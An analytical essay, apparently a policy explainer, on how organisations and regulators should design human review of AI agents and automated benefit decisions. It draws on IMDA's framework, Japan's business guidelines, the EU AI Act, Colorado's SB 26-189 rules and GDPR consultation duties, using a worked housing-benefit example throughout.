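Applying the second item literally could overwhelm the benefits agency. If the agent sent 2,000 letters a day, approving each day's letters would take 67 hours. Nobody can unsend a letter, but a second letter can correct a mistaken reminder about a missing payslip. After a mistaken refusal, however, a family may lose its home before any correction arrives. The agency should therefore give more weight to whether it can reverse the harm than to whether it can reverse the action.

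IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement. At the most cautious level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or after failures. At the loosest, a person observes and may audit the agent's actions later. One agent can work at different levels for different tasks. The agency might let the agent open files freely, require approval for refusals, and have officials audit the reminders.

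The level can also change over time. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them as they work. The agency could have officials approve the first 1,000 refusals and relax that requirement only if the results are good enough.

A checkpoint's reliability depends on how it is enforced. For riskier actions, IMDA advises organisations to consider building limits into the system rather than writing them into the agent's instructions. For example, an organisation can block access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. By the same reasoning, the agency's letter system should block any refusal that an official has not approved. Telling the agent to ask first is less reliable, because the agent may misread the instruction.

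IMDA also suggests denying an action by default when the approval process breaks down, such as when no supervisor is available. This works well if the action would stop a family's benefit, since the family keeps receiving it until an official returns, but badly if the action would restore a payment the agency had wrongly stopped. The agency therefore needs to set a default for each type of action, based on which outcome does less harm until an official can decide.

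### Approving limits instead of actions

A person can also approve the limits of a task once, before the agent starts. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that defines which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept, and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them.

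The director makes one careful decision a month instead of approving each salary. This arrangement suits frequent, repetitive work with limits that are easy to state in numbers, but it does not catch mistakes within those limits. The maximum transfer equals the base salaries plus a margin, so if salaries come to $1 million and the margin is 5 per cent, the agent could overpay people by up to $50,000 without exceeding the maximum. It could also pay one employee too much and another too little, and the total would look right.

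Housing benefit is harder to handle this way. The agency could cap the number of refusals per day so that a sudden fault would harm fewer families. But no numerical limit can determine whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline.

IMDA suggests that when an agent plans its own work, a person might edit the plan before the agent carries it out. This can stop an early mistake from causing later ones. For example, if the plan starts by checking a claimant's income against last year's tax record, an official who knows that the claimant has since lost their job can correct that step. An official who sees only the finished refusal letter would have to work backwards to find the error. Plan review is less useful when the agent changes course halfway through, which IMDA lists among the risks of agents. The task should therefore go back to the official if the agent departs significantly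 from the approved plan.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. IMDA calls this alert fatigue and recommends short requests that explain the risk, without pages of logs. For high-risk actions, it suggests organisations could require the person to write a justification before approving or rejecting. Requiring one for either answer keeps approval from becoming the easier choice.

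CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, shows how a developer can cut the number of requests. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, its default settings work as follows:

| Action | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Reading files | None |
| Changing files | Yes, and the approval lasts for that session |
| Running a system command | Yes, and the approval can be permanent for that project or command |
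| Fetching something from the internet | Yes |

Each remembered approval saves the user an interruption, but it also covers actions the user has not seen. Tencent's CodeBuddy therefore asks again when a command looks suspicious. In Tencent's example, a developer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for a later command that begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file to the computer. This works only if the monitoring detects the difference, so the user's safety again depends on a selection rule.

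CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in ordinary language. For a database backup, it tells the user that the command will make a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged. Many users could not work that out from the command. The explanation helps only if it is accurate, and IMDA warns that the reasoning an AI model displays may not faithfully explain what it does. It also warns that people who use agents to write software may lack the expertise to judge the result. A user who can't read code has to rely on the explanation when approving a command.

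Users and organisations can adjust CodeBuddy's settings to the project. Looser permissions may be reasonable for a prototype that has no access to live systems, and stricter ones for a project that handles passwords or customer data. This helps save attention for the actions that need it, but the people most tired of approving requests also have the strongest reason to loosen the settings.

IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Version 1.5 added two indicators, the override rate (how often people reject or change the agent's actions) and the time people take to respond. A low override rate may mean people approve everything without reading it, and very short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

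Neither approval rates nor response times are enough on their own to show whether a reviewer is careful. If 1 per cent of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of all requests, and so does a careless one who rejects 1 per cent at random. Response times are a little more informative. An official who spends four seconds on a file that needs two minutes has not read it, but one who spends two minutes may not have read it either. Planting known mistakes in the queue would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

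IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'. The agency should interpret such differences carefully. If nine officials approve 99.9 per cent of requests without reading them and a tenth rejects 3 per cent, the tenth may be the only one reviewing them. Rejection targets would make things worse, since officials can meet them by blocking correct decisions.

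### Japan's business guidelines

Japan gives businesses more freedom over where a person intervenes. The *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), which the country's communications and economy ministries issued on 31 March, are not legally binding. The ministries want businesses to adopt safeguards voluntarily and in proportion to the risk. They define an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", including systems with only some autonomy. A system that requests approval for every payment can therefore still count as an AI agent.

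The official summary, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), says businesses should consider timely human intervention, instead of letting AI decide alone, to prevent unfair results. It also says people should make a reasonable judgement when a business uses an AI output to help evaluate a particular person or group. This second principle resembles a fixed list of decisions that need human involvement, because it applies to evaluating people whatever the error rate. Neither principle specifies whether the person should act before the decision or on appeal, although "timely" suggests that an appeal after an eviction would be too late.

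The guidelines are more specific about how to approve something. To guard against over-reliance, the ministries recommend that people independently consider the reasons for an AI judgement before approving it. If that takes an official at the benefits agency half an hour per case, the 300 selected actions a day need 150 hours instead of 10. The agency could spare the time for refusals but hardly for every update to a record, so choosing the checkpoints well matters more when each approval takes longer.

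The Japanese-language annex, published on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications website, applies the same concern to hiring. A company that leaves the final decision to a person may still be held responsible for that decision if it ignores the risk of automation bias. A footnote adds that agents could make over-reliance, accidents and job losses more complicated and more serious. But the annex also treats excessive caution as a risk, for example when a business refuses to use AI until no danger remains or adds so many safeguards that nobody can act.

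The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, reports that another part of the annex covers agents directly. According to its summary, businesses should pay attention to building in mechanisms for human judgement and to giving agents only the access they need. The two measures support each other. If an agent cannot delete records, for example, no official has to decide whether to approve a deletion.

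### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, so the existing rules apply. An agent that decides housing benefit claims would be high-risk for the same reason as any other software that does so, and its provider would have to meet the oversight requirements of Article 14 once they take effect. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and may develop further strategies if needed.

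It is less clear that Article 14 suits agents than that it covers them. The article requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, reverse it and stop the system safely. These abilities are easiest to picture when a system makes one recommendation and a person considers it. But an agent may take 40 actions in five databases before anyone looks. If those actions end in a refusal, an official who cancels it does not necessarily undo the earlier ones, such as changing an address, closing a file or messaging a landlord.

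Fast agents also make it harder to meet the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An official may have the power to intervene, such as a working stop button, but not know that it should be used until it is too late. When several agents work together, each using the previous one's output, the official who sees the final result may not know which agent made a mistake.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If an official halts the agent after it has ended a claimant's old benefit but before it has started the new one, the claimant receives neither. Article 14 requires a safe halt, which a provider could reasonably read as a duty to design for this situation. For instance, the agent could start the new benefit before ending the old one, or the system could restore the earlier records whenever someone interrupts the task.

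The wording of Article 14 seems flexible enough for agents, particularly because it ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy, but it leaves the hard choices to providers and the unfinished technical standards. A provider could comply by requiring approval before irreversible steps, logging every action, and making the other steps easy to undo. If another provider offered a stop button and a long log and claimed to comply, that claim would be hard to disprove until the Commission or a standards body specifies what effective oversight of an agent involves.

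The requirements for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, but a general-purpose agent, such as an office assistant that can use any program on a computer, has no single purpose. If an official uses it to sort benefit claims, it may be doing high-risk work with oversight that its provider designed for booking meetings. The official's agency would do well to block such uses until it has set up suitable checkpoints.

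### Costs that assessments leave out

An assessment that counts only salaries leaves out the time claimants spend waiting. When officials review every decision, families with valid claims also wait. If the software approves 40,000 claims a year and review adds ten days to each, those families wait a total of 400,000 extra days for money the agency owes them. Reviewing only refusals avoids that delay, but a claimant whose refusal sits in a queue for a month still cannot appeal against it or make other plans.

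Queues also grow faster than one might expect. Suppose one official can review 30 requests an hour. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (30 − requests per hour) hours.

The average rises from 10 minutes at 24 requests an hour to an hour at 29. A team that looks efficient because everyone is always busy can therefore cause long delays, and its managers will be tempted to shorten reviews to clear the backlog. The agency needs some spare capacity, though this can easily look like waste in an assessment.

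Review can take up most of the time that remains after automation. In another of IMDA's case studies, a Singapore company called Cyber Sierra built agents that answer security and compliance questionnaires for a large financial institution in Hong Kong. The agents cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. If a questionnaire had 300 questions and an employee spent two minutes reviewing each answer, review would take 10 hours, 40 times as long as the agents' work. The institution would still save about 90 hours, but a plan that allowed only 15 minutes would badly underestimate the time needed.

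Loss of skill takes longer to show. In version 1.5, IMDA added material on how this loss can threaten an organisation's ability to keep working when its agents fail. If the benefits software broke down for two weeks, the agency would need people who could decide claims by hand. It could keep them in practice by giving them 500 files a year without the software's answer. At an extra half hour per file, this would add 250 hours of work a year. It would also give the agency an up-to-date comparison between its officials and the software.

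The assessment should also cover reviewers' working conditions. At two minutes per action, an official makes 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift without a break, nearly all of them approvals. The work is dull, but a single lapse can cause a family to lose its home, and auditors also check how long each decision takes. Reviewers are likely to leave, and their replacements need training. The agency could rotate staff between reviewing agents' actions and deciding claims themselves. This makes the work less monotonous and maintains their skills, but leaves fewer people available for review at any one time.

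If these drawbacks are serious enough, a different design may be better. An agency that cannot find enough officials for prior approval should not say it requires it. It could have the software handle fewer claims, or let the software approve claims and leave refusals to people.

### What review adds besides corrections

Human review has benefits beyond correcting mistakes. An official who has read the file can explain a refusal to the claimant. Someone who receives a letter that reads "income not verified" may send the same payslips again, while an official can explain that the agency needs a statement from the employer. This explanation helps the claimant even when the refusal was correct, and the agency avoids processing a second application that would fail for the same reason. But the official must understand the reason for the refusal, so a reviewer who merely approves the agent's summary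 can add little.

Human review may help more by revealing faults the provider can fix than by correcting individual cases. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong refusals each year involve the same type of foreign payslip. If officials only correct individual cases, they catch about 12 of those 20 each year. If they notice the pattern and the provider repairs the fault, all 20 mistakes disappear, including the eight or so that officials would have missed. Reviewing a small sample can therefore be worth more than the one or two refusals it directly corrects, if it leads to a repair like this.

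Officials' corrections can improve the software only if they reach the people who can change it. According to IMDA's case study of X0PA, which supplies AI agents for recruitment, recruiters decide at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. They can override the agents' recommendations and give feedback, which can be used to improve the system. X0PA also trains them to watch for known weaknesses in the agents, such as misinterpreting unusual careers. A recruiter who notices that the system undervalues people who took time off to raise children can override its recommendation for the current applicant and report the problem, which can help later applicants.

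Feedback can also spread a reviewer's mistakes. If recruiters tend to override recommendations in favour of people like themselves, a system that learns from those overrides may repeat the preference across thousands of applications. The organisation should therefore check a sample of the corrections before using them, and compare results across groups afterwards. At the benefits agency, a senior official could confirm each proposed software change against the original files. This would take a few hours per change and protect every claimant it affects.

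## Who applies the test and how it can be avoided

The organisation that would have to pay for reviewers usually decides whether it needs any. If an official spends half an hour on each of the benefits agency's 10,000 refusals a year and an hour's work costs $40, review costs $200,000 a year. The agency saves that money if it finds that other measures have reduced the risk enough. Claimants are harmed if the finding is wrong, but they normally have no part in making it. The provider has a similar interest to the agency's, because software is easier to sell if the buyer doesn't need staff to check it.

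The estimate can come out too low without anyone lying. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, above the agency's limit of 100. Of these, 70 are among the 500 refusals sent to self-employed claimants, whose files take longest to check. To save time, the assessor leaves those files out of the trial. The other 9,500 refusals contain 80 mistakes, a rate of 0.84 per cent. The agency applies that rate to all 10,000 refusals, estimates 84 mistakes, and concludes that it needs no reviewer.

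It is just as easy to overstate the safeguards. Suppose the software would wrongly refuse 400 households without any safeguards, and two technical fixes, tested separately, each prevent half of the mistakes. An assessor might multiply the results:

400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100.

That is just within the limit. But if both fixes prevent the same mistakes, 200 remain. The agency can find out only by testing the two fixes together.

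A manager who expects to be blamed for any mistake may instead exaggerate the risk and assign reviewers everywhere, which wastes money and delays decisions. But where review is expensive and claimants seldom complain, assessors are mostly under pressure to require too little of it.

### The nominal reviewer

An organisation can also add a reviewer who does almost nothing. An official who spends ten seconds on each of the 10,000 refusals a year needs about 28 hours, instead of 5,000. This makes little difference to the claimants. But some laws apply only if software decides alone or has enough influence on the decision, and the agency may then escape duties under those laws to notify claimants, explain refusals and hear appeals, as well as any duty to review.

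Khan describes American bills that explicitly exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if there is any human review, for example of a health care document. Under these bills, even a cursory review can become an "escape clause".

Technology companies and their lobbyists want state legislators to exempt systems with a human in the loop, according to MLex's *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation*. They argue, among other things, that an exemption would foster compliance. In comments on Colorado's new law, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. CCIA argued that unclear rules could discourage innovation, disrupt routine business and hiring, and leave companies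 facing different requirements in different states.

The argument has some merit, because an agency has less reason to keep a careful official if the law treats that official's use of a software tool the same as software acting alone. But "full decision authority" describes what an official is allowed to do, and an official who spends ten seconds on each file has that authority too. An exemption is much harder to abuse if it depends on what the reviewer actually does.

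California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, come closer to this. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The official with ten seconds would fail the second condition. But the business first judges whether its own reviewers qualify, so a weak arrangement may go unnoticed until somebody investigates.

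Another solution is to apply the duty whether or not a person reviews the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* require an organisation to assess certain risky profiling of individuals before the profiling starts. The 2024 text applies this duty to solely automated processing, processing that a person reviews, and processing in which a person is more closely involved, so an organisation cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. This approach works well for assessments and notices, which are useful whoever makes the decision, but it cannot work for a duty to add a reviewer where a competent one is already in place.

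### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

The EU AI Act has its own way out for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and public benefits. Under Article 6(3), as passed in 2024, such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider can rely on this if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

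- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting a claimant's documents by type;
- improving the result of completed human work, such as polishing the language of an official's letter;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating a payslip before an official reads it.

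Only the exemption for detecting patterns depends on human review, and it requires a person to have made the assessment already. Software that proposes refusals for an official to sign does not qualify, because nobody has assessed the claim before the software does. A tool that compares officials' finished decisions and identifies an official who refuses unusually many foster carers could qualify, provided a colleague rereads those files before the agency changes anything. The exemption would not apply if the agency reversed decisions whenever the tool flagged them.

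The Act does not define "proper". Ten seconds of review per file can hardly be enough, but the exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so the provider's own instructions strongly affect whether it applies. A provider could write instructions requiring a qualified official to reread every flagged file, classify the tool as low-risk on that basis, and then sell it to an agency with no staff to do the rereading.

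The exemption for preparatory tasks may be easier to stretch. A provider could classify a summary of a claim as preparatory, but if the summary omits the letter explaining why the claimant missed a deadline, an official who reads only the summary will probably refuse the claim. A regulator could object by citing the phrase about materially influencing the outcome, and the provider could answer that the official was supposed to read the whole file.

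An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, health or behaviour. Software that predicts whether a claimant will report income honestly would therefore be high-risk, even if an official carefully reviewed its predictions.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and give the document to the authorities on request. The Act as passed also requires it to register the system in an EU database, which lets outsiders see that it has claimed an exemption. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These checks are useful but mostly come after the system is on the market.

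### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado has dealt with the nominal reviewer most directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 law on high-risk AI that had never taken effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new Act drops the earlier law's impact assessments, risk management programmes and duty of reasonable care. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to estimate residual risk, and its duties depend on the kind of decision and how much the software influenced it.

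The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It covers deployers "doing business in Colorado", which plainly includes a company that decides benefit claims under contract. It is less clear whether the phrase includes a public agency that decides claims itself.

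The Act covers a system if it "materially influences" such a decision. The system's output must be more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter), and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The Act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person and produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exclusion carries the same danger as the EU's exemption for preparatory tasks, because a summary can change a decision by leaving something out.

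A deployer of a covered system must tell people that it uses one. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and the main factors behind the output. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

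This definition is stronger than most because it covers the reviewer's conduct as well as their powers. But the review happens only on request and after the decision. The Act does not suspend a refusal in the meantime, so a family could be evicted before anyone reviews its file.

### The presumption in Colorado's rules

The Act lets the attorney general adopt presumptions about what counts as material influence. An August 2026 draft offered two standards for public comment. Under the first, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a factor was de minimis only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could rebut the presumption of influence by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The department chose the second standard for its October draft. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), that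 standard would make it easier for deployers to escape the Act.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they cover both activities. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes the rules on when a system influences a decision. The rules presume that a system materially influenced a decision if it produced a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

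The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, that evidence includes whether the person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise for an independent review;
- made a decision that went against the output.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence that the manager read the samples and held the interviews. That defence fails if the manager takes whoever the software ranks first and reads nothing else.

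For the benefits software, this removes most of the financial incentive to use a nominal reviewer. An official who spends ten seconds on a file cannot have reviewed substantial information, and the system's log would show how little time was spent. An official who spends half an hour on the payslips and income records could meet the conditions, but escaping the Act this way would cost the deployer roughly as much as real review.

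The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft, which applied the presumption when the software's output was consistent with the decision. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw adds that this weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all. Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

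Crenshaw is right that agreement with the output does not prove that the output influenced the decision. But agreement cannot rule out influence either, so it is reasonable to ask the deployer for the logs, staff schedules and case notes it holds, which could settle the question. The objection about incentives is weaker because careful review can rebut the presumption. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on the deployer seeing the output, and disagreement with the output helps the deployer's case. A manager could therefore encourage staff to reject a few recommendations just to create a record of disagreement, so an investigator should give disagreements little weight unless the files contain reasons for them.

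The October draft also let deployers rebut the presumption by pointing to fixed cut-offs that they applied consistently. This suits a rule such as refusing every household above an income limit, because people chose the limit. It is less suitable when software works out the income, because the software might misread a foreign payslip and the agency would then apply its limit to the wrong figure.

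A successful rebuttal takes the system outside the Act, so claimants lose the notice and the right to a second review, even though a careful official can still be wrong. That is tolerable if the agency offers ordinary appeals. Without them, a claimant may be better off when the first reviewer was careless, because the Act then guarantees a second review.

Enforcement is also weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, violators generally have 60 days to fix a curable violation before facing action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Staney also reports that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI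 company xAI.

### Reasons, proof and audit

Requiring written reasons is the easiest way to check an assessment. For each measure it rejects, the agency would record the cost, the number of mistakes the measure would prevent, and the standard of reasonableness it applied. An entry such as "Retraining costs $900,000 a year and would prevent 400 wrongful refusals" gives a regulator two figures to check, while "Retraining is too expensive" gives none. The agency should record its reasons before it buys the software, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to defend the purchase.

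Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. These may include version numbers and documents on changes made to reduce harm. Deployers don't have to record why they rejected a measure, because the Act requires no assessment in which they would explain this.

A rule that requires written reasons also needs to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is thin. A claimant who has to prove that a reviewer spent ten seconds on a file will nearly always fail, because the agency has the log. Placing the burden on the deployer gives it a reason to keep the log and to test its safeguards before anyone asks. The same approach would suit a rule that requires human oversight for risks that other measures cannot reasonably mitigate.

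This burden is heavier for small organisations. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's covers only businesses above certain thresholds. A landlord with six flats and one tenant-screening tool cannot run experiments on reviewers. Colorado eases the burden somewhat by requiring developers to supply instructions for monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review.

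Outside auditors help most when they choose what to examine. In the agency's case, a random sample of 200 refusals would include about ten involving self-employed claimants, and one or two of those would be mistakes. An auditor who suspected a problem and drew 200 refusals from that group alone would expect to find 28 mistakes. If the agency chose the files, the auditor might see none of the mistakes.

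An auditor who depends on the agency for next year's contract has an incentive problem too. A regulator could reduce it by assigning the auditor, or by having a second auditor repeat a few randomly chosen audits. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including benefits software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves before sale, and no outside body is required to check their work.

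### Asking the regulator first

Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it begins processing personal data if its impact assessment indicates that the processing would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Read literally, this refers to the risk before safeguards, so many projects would need consultation. Recital 94 supports a narrower reading, limited to risks that the organisation cannot mitigate by reasonable means.

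The organisation sends the regulator its impact assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the law, for example because the organisation has not identified or mitigated the risk well enough, the regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this deadline by six weeks for complex cases and can pause it while waiting for information. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

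A regulator that has seen twenty benefits systems may spot a group of claimants that the agency overlooked. But on the narrower reading, whether the regulator sees the file depends on the organisation's own estimate. The agency that left out self-employed claimants and arrived at 84 wrongful refusals would conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable and consult nobody. A better trigger would rest on facts that the assessor cannot easily adjust, such as the number of people affected or whether a refusal can lead to eviction. Regulators would then receive more files, so legislators would have to provide the staff to read them.

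### After updates and incidents

An assessment applies to one version of a system in one setting. Colorado's Act requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, meaning changes the developer knows or should know are likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. It does not require deployers to test the system again. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and providers must report serious incidents to the authorities.

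Retesting need not take much staff time. The agency could run both versions of the software on the same 1,000 old files and have an official read only the files on which they disagree. If they disagree on 30, the reading takes 15 hours. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so the agency still needs its original trial to measure those.

The agency should also decide in advance which incidents reopen the assessment. These could include a single eviction after a wrongful refusal, or an unusual number of successful appeals in a month. Agreeing on these triggers beforehand makes it harder for managers to dismiss an incident as an exception.

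### General-purpose models

Some critics think prior assessment is unsuited to general-purpose models. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay on the Colorado law that has since been repealed, accepts that assessment can make sense for a bank that trains a model to predict loan repayment. The bank knows what the model is for, and adopting it is already slow and expensive.

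The essay contrasts the bank with a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute, the imagined model has also designed a new paperwork system, predicted patients' future dental needs and proposed new prices. The dentist needs a report on the model's intended uses before trying it in the business, but cannot list those uses without trying it first. The essay predicts that such laws will lead to centralised plans, cautious committees and surveillance of employees, and it recommends exempting general-purpose models entirely.

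One reader replied that it would be irresponsible to let a system substantially change a business without knowing whether the system could be trusted. A more practical reply is to assess each use instead of the whole model. Drafting invoices needs little or no assessment, while setting different prices for different patients may need a careful one. The dentist can also gain experience before the assessment is due by trying the pricing model on old records, without charging anyone the new prices.

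Colorado's new Act partly follows this approach. It excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such decisions. If officials at the benefits agency pasted claims into a chatbot and asked which to refuse, they would intend it for a consequential decision, so the exclusion should no longer apply.

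The objection still has some force, because staff can invent a new use in an afternoon and nobody may think to assess it. An agency can deal with this by blocking the model's access to claim files until someone has assessed the new use. That restricts experiments with live cases but leaves staff free to use the model for letters and spreadsheets.

### An auditor reads an assessment

Suppose the benefits agency concludes that it needs no further human review and files a short assessment. The table lists the assessment's main statements and the questions an auditor would ask.

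| The agency's statement | The auditor's questions |
|---|---|
| In a trial, 8 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, so we expect 80 a year, below our limit of 100. | Who chose the files? Which groups did they leave out? How uncertain is the estimate? |
| Retraining the model would be too expensive. | What would it cost, how many mistakes would it prevent, and could other agencies share the cost? |
| An official confirms every refusal. | How long does each file take, what else does the official read, and has anyone tested the catch rate? |
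| The provider updates the software regularly. | Which version did the agency test, and what has changed since? |
| The head of operations approved this assessment. | Does the same person's budget pay for reviewers? |

The trial cannot show that there are fewer than 100 wrongful refusals a year. Even if the files were representative, 8 mistakes in 1,000 are compatible with anything from about 35 to 157 a year. According to the staff records, officials spend 28 hours a year confirming refusals, or ten seconds each, so the auditor does not count these checks as a safeguard.

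Next, the auditor learns that the trial left out self-employed claimants, draws 200 of their refusals and finds 28 wrong. For the 500 refusals in that group, this suggests 70 mistakes. At the trial's rate of 0.8 per cent, the other 9,500 refusals contain 76:

70 + 76 = 146 wrongful refusals a year.

The risk is significant after all, but the agency does not have to spend $200,000 on reviewing everything. Officials could properly check the 500 refusals to self-employed claimants in 250 hours, for $10,000. If they caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, 104 wrongful refusals would remain, still slightly too many. Alternatively, officials could decide all 2,000 claims a year from self-employed people without the software. At half an hour each, that would cost $40,000. If the officials wrongly refused 15 households, the total number of wrongful refusals would fall to 91.
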